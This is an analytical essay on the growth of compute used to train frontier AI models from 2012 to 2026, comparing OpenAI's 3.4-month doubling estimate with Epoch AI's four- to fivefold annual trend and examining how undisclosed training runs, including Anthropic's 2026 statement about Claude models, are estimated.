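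Twelve of the 15 results have a published compute figure. Eleven are in OpenAI's appendix, and the twelfth, 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, is in Carey (2018), *Interpreting AI compute trends*. A straight line fitted to those twelve on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of about 3.2 months. Excluding AlphaGo Zero raises it to about 3.6 months, and excluding DQN as well raises it to about 4.1. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 360,000 and the last by about 24,000.

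Errors in the individual estimates matter less. If AlexNet's figure were three times too low and AlphaGo Zero's three times too high, the doubling time between them would be 4.1 months.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tested the result with more data in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 31 notable systems from the same period, whether or not the systems used a lot of compute. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, or about 20-fold to 4-fold growth a year. Even with twice as many systems, the interval is too wide to tell whether compute grew fivefold or fifteenfold a year, but it rules out anything like the 1.4-fold annual growth of Moore's law. Sevilla and colleagues also advise against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because outliers tend to dominate such trends.

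### Small runs and older runs

Amodei and Hernandez added a list of recent results that had mattered a great deal and used very little compute. One was the 2017 Transformer; AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used about 20,000 times as much. OpenAI estimated that the first translation system with an attention mechanism, the idea on which the Transformer builds, took 0.018 petaflop/s-days. The others all took less than 0.006:

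- generative adversarial networks, which produce images by setting two networks against each other;
- Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers;
- Adam, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training;
- the variational autoencoder, another image generator, which took less than 0.0000055.

The authors wrote that these results were not material to their quantitative analysis. That is true of the slope, but the results matter a good deal for what the slope means. Adam and the Transformer both came from experiments too small for the chart, and both became standard parts of the largest language models. However, the list leaves out failed experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas even when each one needs little compute.

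In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. For about ten older results they aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because many papers included few details about the computers used. These rough estimates have a limited effect on the two-year doubling time, because the 53 years from 1959 to 2012 contain more than 26 doublings at that pace. If the estimates at the two ends were each off by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between about 19 and 32 months.

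OpenAI also noted that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, hardly show in the data. But the addendum covers only systems that learn, so it omits expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment in those decades. Sastry and colleagues suggested that the pace had depended on how much compute was available and how much researchers were willing to spend. They advised governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of it was becoming too expensive for universities.

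### The case that growth would continue

Amodei and Hernandez argued that the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. Startups were designing chips for AI, and some claimed their chips would soon deliver far more operations per watt. Researchers could also combine the new ways of using many chips, which would multiply the gains. Spending had room to grow too. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware behind the largest runs had cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. Companies were using most of their neural-network compute to serve users, and they could switch some of those chips to training.

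OpenAI cautioned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip, and that past trends could not show how long this one would last. It concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term.

Greg Brockman was less guarded six weeks later, when he testified at a House Science Committee (2018) hearing on 26 June. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* cites the study under the heading "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". He wrote "We expect this trend to continue", and forecast substantial increases in compute every year for at least five years. He thought it unwise to be too confident either way about whether that would be enough for AGI.

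### How soon the growth would become unaffordable

Ryan Carey's post, which appeared in July 2018, works out when the money would run out. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of an operation was falling much more slowly, tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His formula is slightly off. The right answer is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his deadlines forward by a few months.)

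Ryan Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. He set the limit for a private experiment at $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research in a year. For the US government he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If training compute kept growing at the rate OpenAI had found, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. A new kind of chip that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend had to end within a decade unless AI itself transformed the economy.

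Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Using Google's advertised prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, they calculated that if OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. On the same trend, a single run would cost more than a year of the Apollo programme at its height by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar could buy doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later.

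Lohn and Musser also described two limits unrelated to price: the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating them. They estimated, generously, that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. Even so, by December 2025 the model on the trend line would need all the world's data-centre AI chips for three years. If their estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year. Coordination was a problem because large models no longer fitted on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021, occupied 280 GPUs that constantly had to exchange results. Lohn and Musser thought this traffic was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

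The arithmetic in these arguments is hard to fault, and the speed of the trend strengthens them, because even large errors about budgets or chips shift the deadline by only months. But they apply only to growth at that speed. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* accepts that growth far above Moore's law cannot continue for many years, but it assumes a slower doubling time of six months and allows 8 to 18 years before growth falls back to the old rate.

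### Whether faster growth brings AGI nearer

OpenAI presented the trend it found as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel (2018) thought the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion.

If compute was a main cause of progress between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, someone who assumed that it had followed Moore's law would have credited that progress to fewer than three doublings. OpenAI had found 18, so each doubling had produced only about a sixth as much progress as that person believed. Such rapid growth was also bound to end sooner. If it then fell to one doubling every two years, doublings would come a seventh as often, and progress from compute would slow accordingly. Ben Garfinkel pointed out that people treat rising inputs as a bad sign in drug development, where research spending has risen exponentially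 while the flow of new drugs has stayed flat. He wanted a good reason for treating AI differently.

Garfinkel suggested one argument himself in a footnote: there might be a threshold, such as the compute needed to match a human brain, beyond which AI could quickly learn most of what people do. Faster growth in compute would then mean reaching the threshold sooner, even if each earlier doubling had improved AI only slightly. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could defend every step of this argument, and Carey's figures show why. Carey calculated the compute needed to simulate a brain through 18 years of childhood. His middle estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, but published estimates of the brain's computing power implied anything from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest figure, and the trend would have become unaffordable before anyone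 reached the highest.

Two years later, in Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez called the result a "modest update towards more progress" and said that the conclusion was not obvious. He agreed that progress would slow if compute had been driving it and growth in compute stopped. But the possibility of thresholds moved him towards expecting more progress. He believed that the human brain was mostly a chimpanzee brain scaled up about four times, so one more large increase in compute might produce a surprising new ability. He also said that the study had not shown whether compute mattered more than data or algorithms, a gap he tried to narrow with a 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency.

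Garfinkel makes the stronger argument in this exchange about what the data imply. The 15 data points are consistent with high returns that are about to end, low returns that are about to end, and a threshold just beyond the data. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowing how much each increase in compute improves a system, which OpenAI's chart does not measure.

### What happened after 2018

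Measured by the single largest run, the trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice as much compute. At the earlier growth rate, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

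Lohn and Musser nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3. They could say this because they measured growth from a fitted line instead of from the record. On that line, the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days, about five times what GPT-3 used. Traced back to October 2017, the same line gives only about 36 petaflop/s-days, a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier at the end of the period, it made growth up to that point look faster and growth afterwards look slower.

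Carey was right that the trend would end, and his forecast was better than Brockman's five-year expectation, which he had called bold. But money did not end it. Lohn and Musser thought that GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero and far less than $20 billion. Sevilla and colleagues suggested other possible causes, including the chip shortage that began in 2020, the difficulty of building very large clusters, and models that companies kept secret. They also thought that AlphaGo Zero might have been a prestige project on which DeepMind was willing to spend far more than usual. Hardware had not become as cheap as hoped, either. According to Lohn and Musser, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 offered only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, although lower-precision arithmetic made training two to three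 times faster.

Growth then resumed at a slower rate, about fivefold a year for the leading language models. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. That is about a thousandth of the value on Lohn and Musser's line for that date, so they were right that the trend was unsustainable.

Lohn and Musser's broader forecast was much less accurate. They expected future progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and chips than on massive increases in compute, and they advised governments to concentrate on talent rather than on outspending rivals. But Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the prices they assumed, it would have cost $2.6 billion, more than the $2 billion run they had described as affordable for a nation-state. They had shown that one very fast rate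 of growth was impossible, but they gave too little weight to the possibility that compute would grow at a slower, still fast rate.

Grok 4 also came within about 15% of Carey's middle estimate for a simulated childhood, three and a half years later than if the old trend had continued. It was not AGI by OpenAI's definition. This does not refute Carey, whose comparison applied only if the learning algorithm was as efficient as the brain's, but it does show that a compute threshold is a poor predictor without that condition. Garfinkel's pessimistic reading has not come true either. He had expected that, without major changes, progress would slow fairly soon and then disappoint. Growth in AI spending was one such change, and by 2026 the best models were improving faster than before.

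Chip supply may be the next limit. Even OpenAI had a small share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a leading laboratory can still increase its compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years, after which the laboratories' growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez cited the world's trillion-dollar hardware budget as evidence that absolute limits were far away, but capital spending on AI alone is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

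## Larger datasets of training runs, from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from 15 results, one of which, AlphaGo Zero, strongly affected it. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published estimates for 123 systems and used 31 of them to check OpenAI's result. Epoch AI now keeps a database of more than 3,200 systems, though only some have a compute estimate. The larger samples gave slower growth, about four- to fivefold a year, and later models have fit that rate far better than OpenAI's. They also showed how much the estimated growth rate depends on which models researchers count.

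### 123 systems and three eras

To enter the 2022 dataset, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the state of the art. It also had to stand out in some way, such as through more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a notable product. Recent papers are hard to assess by these standards, so Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgment to choose systems from 2020 onwards. They excluded five systems that had used far less compute than others of their time. These were often from new areas such as computer poker.

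They then fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale to three groups.

| Group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, without the very large projects | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Very large projects, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The first rate is close to Moore's law, and the second is about 4.3-fold growth a year. Sevilla and colleagues dated the start of the deep learning era to 2010 rather than 2012, the year of AlexNet, because researchers were already training large neural networks on GPUs by 2010. Starting in 2012 changes the doubling time by only about a tenth of a month.

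The third group is the paper's most original finding and its least secure. It starts with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, in late 2015. AlphaGo and the projects that followed it at large companies used about a hundred times as much compute as expected from the existing trend. But Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these projects by eye on the chart, then found a numerical rule that reproduced their choice. Under this rule, a project counted as very large if its compute, on the logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time. Their tables put 16 to 20 systems in the group, with doubling times from 9.9 to 10.7 months. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 brings in 32 systems and lengthens the doubling time to 11.6 months.

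They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction, and their own data give a reason to doubt it. The fitted line for very large projects was more than a thousand times higher than the line for everything else at the start of 2016, but only about thirty times higher by early 2022. If ordinary systems were catching up that fast, the large projects may have been an early burst of spending by a few companies rather than a separate trend.

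### Why the doubling time rose from 3.4 months to 5.7

In the 2022 dataset, training compute doubled every 3.7 months over the years OpenAI had studied, so better estimates do not explain the difference. Sevilla and colleagues offered two other explanations.

Sevilla and colleagues considered two possible explanations for the steepness of OpenAI's trend. The first was that a single trend had slowed down. Training compute in their dataset doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, in December 2017, and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. The second was that OpenAI may have mixed two trends. Without the very large projects, the doubling time barely changed, from 4.5 months before AlphaZero to 4.2 months after it, while the doubling time for the very large projects rose from 3 months to 8.7. If so, OpenAI's line was steeper than the ordinary trend because its chart began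 with ordinary systems and ended with very large ones. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation because it fitted what happened after 2017, and because the large projects had come with a sudden jump in funding.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the overall doubling time of 5.7 months. If compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 in the second, the average over both should lie between those figures, unless compute fell in the middle. The first fitted line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. Even without the very large projects, there is a fivefold drop. This is probably because the dataset has an unusual number of high-compute systems from 2017 and many smaller ones from 2018, not because researchers suddenly cut their budgets. Some of the apparent slowdown therefore comes from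 which papers qualified for the dataset in each year.

Chance could account for the rest of the difference. The 95% interval around the 3.7-month figure extends to 6.2 months, so the data for OpenAI's period do not rule out a doubling time of 5.7 months. The longer dataset is more informative, mainly because it covers more time. Its interval for all systems from 2012 to 2022 is 4.9 to 6.7 months, which excludes 3.4 months.

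These intervals allow for some error in the compute estimates. Sevilla and colleagues had compared different ways of estimating the same system's training compute and expected most of their figures to be accurate to within a factor of about two. They therefore recalculated the trend a thousand times, each time drawing a new random sample of the systems and multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two.

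### Four- to fivefold growth a year

In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary of recent growth, both for notable models in general and the largest ones. It also replaced the rule based on standard deviations with a simpler one that defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

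| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Confidence interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Top ten by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Top ten, with both | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× | 7.0 months |
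| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 5.2 months |

The choice of start date affects growth estimates most for the largest models. Training compute for the top ten models grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020, and Epoch AI found strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018. Including two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, makes the slowdown look sharper. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because, unlike most modern systems, they used most of their compute to play simulated games that generated training data.

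The difference between fields is just as large. Much of the 9.5-fold rate for language models came from catching up with other systems, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's old trend had returned. Language models were small in 2017 compared with the largest systems of any kind. They caught up around the time of GPT-3, in mid-2020, and the largest ones then grew at roughly the general rate. In the 2022 dataset, compute had doubled every 6.0 months for image systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. For the 13 game-playing systems, the interval was wide enough to include a decline in compute.

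Estimated growth is stable under some changes to the selection rule but not others. Counting the top 5 or top 20 models instead of the top 10 leaves growth since 2010 between 5.2- and 5.4-fold a year, but applying the 2022 rule for very large models to the same data lowers it to 3.7-fold. Epoch AI's later breakdown of the trend also changed little when it used the top 5, 10 or 15 models and started in any year from 2017 to 2019. Estimates based on narrower groups of models are less certain. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone appears to have grown 10.9-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only five models, and its interval runs from 4-fold to 63-fold.

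Epoch AI currently estimates that the compute used to train the top five language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gave 4.8-fold a year since 2020. Compounded over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth by about 7,800.

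A separate calculation by Epoch AI covers 428 notable models of every kind since 2010. Its regression gives compute growth of 4.7-fold a year, although the headline above it still gives 4.4. Release date accounts for about 60% of the variation in compute between these models, on a logarithmic scale, so the growth rate describes the average well but is little help in predicting the compute of the next model. In July 2025, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, with an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two days after the release of Grok 4, with 5 × 10²⁶.

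All these figures also describe growth over a decade much more reliably than they describe recent changes. When Epoch AI looked only at notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it estimated that compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval includes both growth close to the pace of Moore's law and growth faster than OpenAI's 2018 trend.

### Extending the old trend to Grok 4

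A growth rate is easier to judge when it has to predict a model that nobody used to calculate it. Grok 4 came out almost eight years after AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days are about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It appeared 92.7 months before Grok 4, which at 3.4 months each is 27.3 doublings:

1.6 × 10²³ × 2²⁷·³ ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP

That is about 52,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at a third of their peak speed, would take more than a century to perform that many operations.

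The result depends heavily on the starting point, so it is worth trying others.

| Trend | Starting point | Prediction for July 2025 (FLOP) | Prediction divided by Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 52,000 |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | GPT-3, May 2020 | 8.5 × 10²⁸ | 170 |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 25 |
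| Fivefold a year | GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 |
| Fourfold a year | GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.75 |

The 3.4-month trend predicts far too much compute for Grok 4 from any reasonable starting point, and error in the Grok 4 estimate can't plausibly explain the gap. If that estimate were ten times too low, the first prediction would still be 5,000 times too high.

Epoch AI's range of four- to fivefold growth a year predicted Grok 4 well. The model appeared more than a year after the 2024 report, and its training compute was equivalent to 4.2-fold growth a year since GPT-3. This is a stricter test than the one in the report, which extended the same rates from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Those predictions were also close, but the rates came from data that included both models. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between 3.2-fold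 growth a year, for notable models, and 6.9-fold, for the top ten. Those rates imply between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, is inside that range, but a ninefold range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast.

AlphaGo Zero is also an awkward starting point because Epoch AI's table of notable models now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure. Starting from the lower figure, a 3.4-month doubling time overshoots Grok 4's training compute by about 200-fold. The lower figure probably leaves out the self-play games that produced the training positions. DeepMind reported updating the network 3.1 million times, using 2,048 board positions each time, and for a network of that size the updates alone take about 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The games were part of the training run, so the higher figure fits the usual definition of training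 compute better. The question of whether to count compute used to generate training examples now also arises for language models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Estimating runs that developers keep secret

The 2022 dataset consisted mostly of published research. Since then, the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting how they train them, and estimates of training compute have become less certain. Sevilla and colleagues expected errors of about a factor of two, but Epoch AI's "speculative" grade allows for a factor of about 31.

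When a developer keeps parameters, training tokens and chip-hours secret, analysts can estimate compute from the training cost or from news reports, which may describe the cluster used and how long it ran. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a passage that Willison quoted. If the cost was $40 million and an H100 cost $2 an hour, the money would have bought 20 million chip-hours, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI lists a similar figure, 3.3 × 10²⁵, but it may have started from the same remark, in which case the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

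The price that customers pay offers a longer and weaker chain of reasoning. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov describes using it for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. A model with more active parameters costs more to run, so its price, together with a guess at the company's profit margin and at how efficiently its chips work, suggests the number of parameters. Nesov arrived at about 650 billion. He then assumed that Anthropic had used 120 training tokens for each active parameter, or 78 trillion in all:

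6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An error in the number of parameters also changes the number of tokens in this calculation, so if the true number of parameters were half as large, the compute would be a quarter as large.

Published details can also mislead. Epoch AI's table lists 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for FLAN, a Google language model from 2021, and 3.6 × 10²³ for LaMDA, another Google language model. Google built both on versions of the same 137-billion-parameter model, so a more than fivefold difference is hard to believe. The higher figure makes FLAN the largest run in the table at the time of its release.

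Many models have no compute estimate. The table runs to September 2025, but it has no flagship model from OpenAI after GPT-4.5, from Google after Gemini 1.5 Pro or from Anthropic after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI drops models without a compute figure from its regression and assumes that the remaining estimates are not biased in one direction. That assumption is harder to justify now than when most developers published their methods, because the gaps are concentrated among the companies with the best models. The missing training runs could be far larger than Grok 4's or considerably smaller, and until December 2026 most outsiders assumed that they were very large.

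### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tended to overestimate the compute used to train the company's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him as saying that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that some had used much less. According to the LessWrong discussion, McCandlish later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

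McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not name the ones below 10²⁶ FLOP. "Most" allows exceptions, and Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could well be among them. A model may also have advanced the frontier early in the year and fallen behind by December. The statement therefore does not show that the most capable Claude model of late 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

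McCandlish had a reason to make Anthropic look efficient, and he said he believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors. But he was also arguing for stricter rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier AI, apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He also acknowledged that publishing the information would put the company at some competitive disadvantage, which makes the information more believable.

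Nesov responded by lowering his estimate for the Opus 4 models to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of his earlier figure, based on a guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter. He cut his hardware estimate only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he also changed his assumption about numerical precision. He had assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, and now thought it had used 16-bit ones, which the same chips process about half as fast. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a laboratory that switches to 8-bit training can double its reported compute without using more chips.

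The disclosure is consistent with the fivefold trend, which describes only the largest runs. Anthropic's models had not been the largest before, either. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2024, about a third of what Google had used for Gemini Ultra three months earlier. If the compute used in the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in July 2026, at least 25 times as much as any Claude model below McCandlish's threshold. Another company may have trained a model that large.

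But the disclosure does weaken the case that the trend continued into 2026. According to Epoch AI, the trend among top-five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Growing fivefold a year from January 2020, it would have reached this level in about September 2025. The largest run with a public estimate dates from July 2025. For the period since then, people have mostly assumed that the leading companies stayed on the trend, but one of them has now disclosed that most of its releases were well below it.

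Ranking models by compute is also unreliable when so many figures are missing. Only three runs in Epoch AI's table exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Gemini Ultra is fifth, at 5 × 10²⁵. A Claude model that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would enter the table's top five and pull the trend down. If Google and OpenAI published the compute of their recent models, the same Claude model might fall well short of the top five.

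The effect may be more serious for the estimates that Epoch AI infers from test scores. This method would probably have overestimated the training compute of recent Claude models. If analysts used it to fill the gaps for 2025 and 2026, training compute would appear to keep rising as long as capabilities did, regardless of how much compute the laboratories actually used. Studies of compute growth should therefore exclude such estimates.

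By February 2025, the largest training run was already a doubtful guide to the best model, although many people treated it as a fair one and the 2024 report had called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". That month, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 three days apart. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about six times as much compute. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as the public could use them, so the order might change in a fairer test. Even so, if capabilities depended on compute alone, a sixfold advantage should have given GPT-4.5 a clear lead.

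Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model. On the day of McCandlish's statement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He argued that progress now came mostly from better algorithms, which made total training compute a much poorer guide to capability than loss. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run.

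That is a forecast, and Anthropic's plans may not match it. The company has postponed pretraining its next frontier model, and Nesov expects that run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. His last guess about Anthropic was several times too high, so this one is uncertain too. A very large run would fit the evidence so far, none of which suggests that extra compute has stopped helping a given developer. Comparing companies shows only that one can get more from each operation than another.

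Anthropic can need a lot of compute even if its final training runs are small. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A final run can benefit from earlier experiments and artificial training data, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used for either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending.

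## How spending, chips and longer runs produced the growth

A developer can increase the compute used in a training run by using more chips, using faster ones, keeping them busier or running them for longer. Since 2018, developers of the largest models have done all four, and modest yearly gains, multiplied together, have produced growth of about fivefold a year. Some of these gains will run out sooner than others, so it matters how much each one contributed.

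### Four factors and their shares

The chip-time method of estimating a run's compute multiplies these four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 63,000 chips and 122 days. At an H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 35%, that comes to:

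63,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 × (122 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the high ends 4.9 × 10²⁶.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Epoch AI found that frontier models released since 2018 used 1.69 times as many chips each year, each 1.41 times as fast, for 1.53 times as long. Together, these rates imply that compute grew 1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 ≈ 3.65-fold a year. That is an increase of 265%, compared with the 163% found by adding 69%, 41% and 53%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly multiple divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

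| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Duration | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |

The product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the duration for others, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. Among models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small.

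In Epoch AI's analysis, the number of chips is the largest factor, and its share rises to 48% when only the five largest models are counted instead of ten. The order of chip speed and longer runs is less certain, because their ranges overlap and starting the analysis in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

### Why longer runs explain a third of the growth, or a fifth

For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that duration grew more slowly, by about 1.4-fold a year. Compute for these models grew fivefold, so the share of longer runs is

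ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.336 ÷ 1.609 ≈ 21%

Yet Epoch AI also credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018. That figure comes from the older breakdown, in which duration grew faster (1.53-fold instead of 1.4-fold) and the three factors together grew more slowly (3.65-fold instead of 5-fold). Using the older duration figure in the calculation above raises the share from 21% to 26%, and using the older combined figure as well raises it to 33%. Each difference therefore accounts for about half of the gap.

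For today's language models, a fifth is the better estimate of the share due to longer runs, because the two growth rates behind it cover roughly the same models. Dividing those rates leaves 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold growth a year from the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation together. If chips still got 1.41 times faster each year, their number must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, allowing for some gain in utilisation, and more chips would account for well over half of the total growth. The 2.5 is calculated from the other factors rather than measured directly, so it includes their errors.

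It may be too high as a long-run rate. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers, measured as the number of chips multiplied by their speed, has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. The older breakdown gives almost the same rate for that product, 2.4-fold. The 3.6-fold rate for language models is much faster. Perhaps their developers began the decade using only part of the machines available and later used whole ones, or several at once. Growth from using more of the available machines cannot continue indefinitely.

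### What a run costs

Compute also equals the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. This rate can't replace the 1.41 for chip speed, because a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much gives no more operations per dollar.

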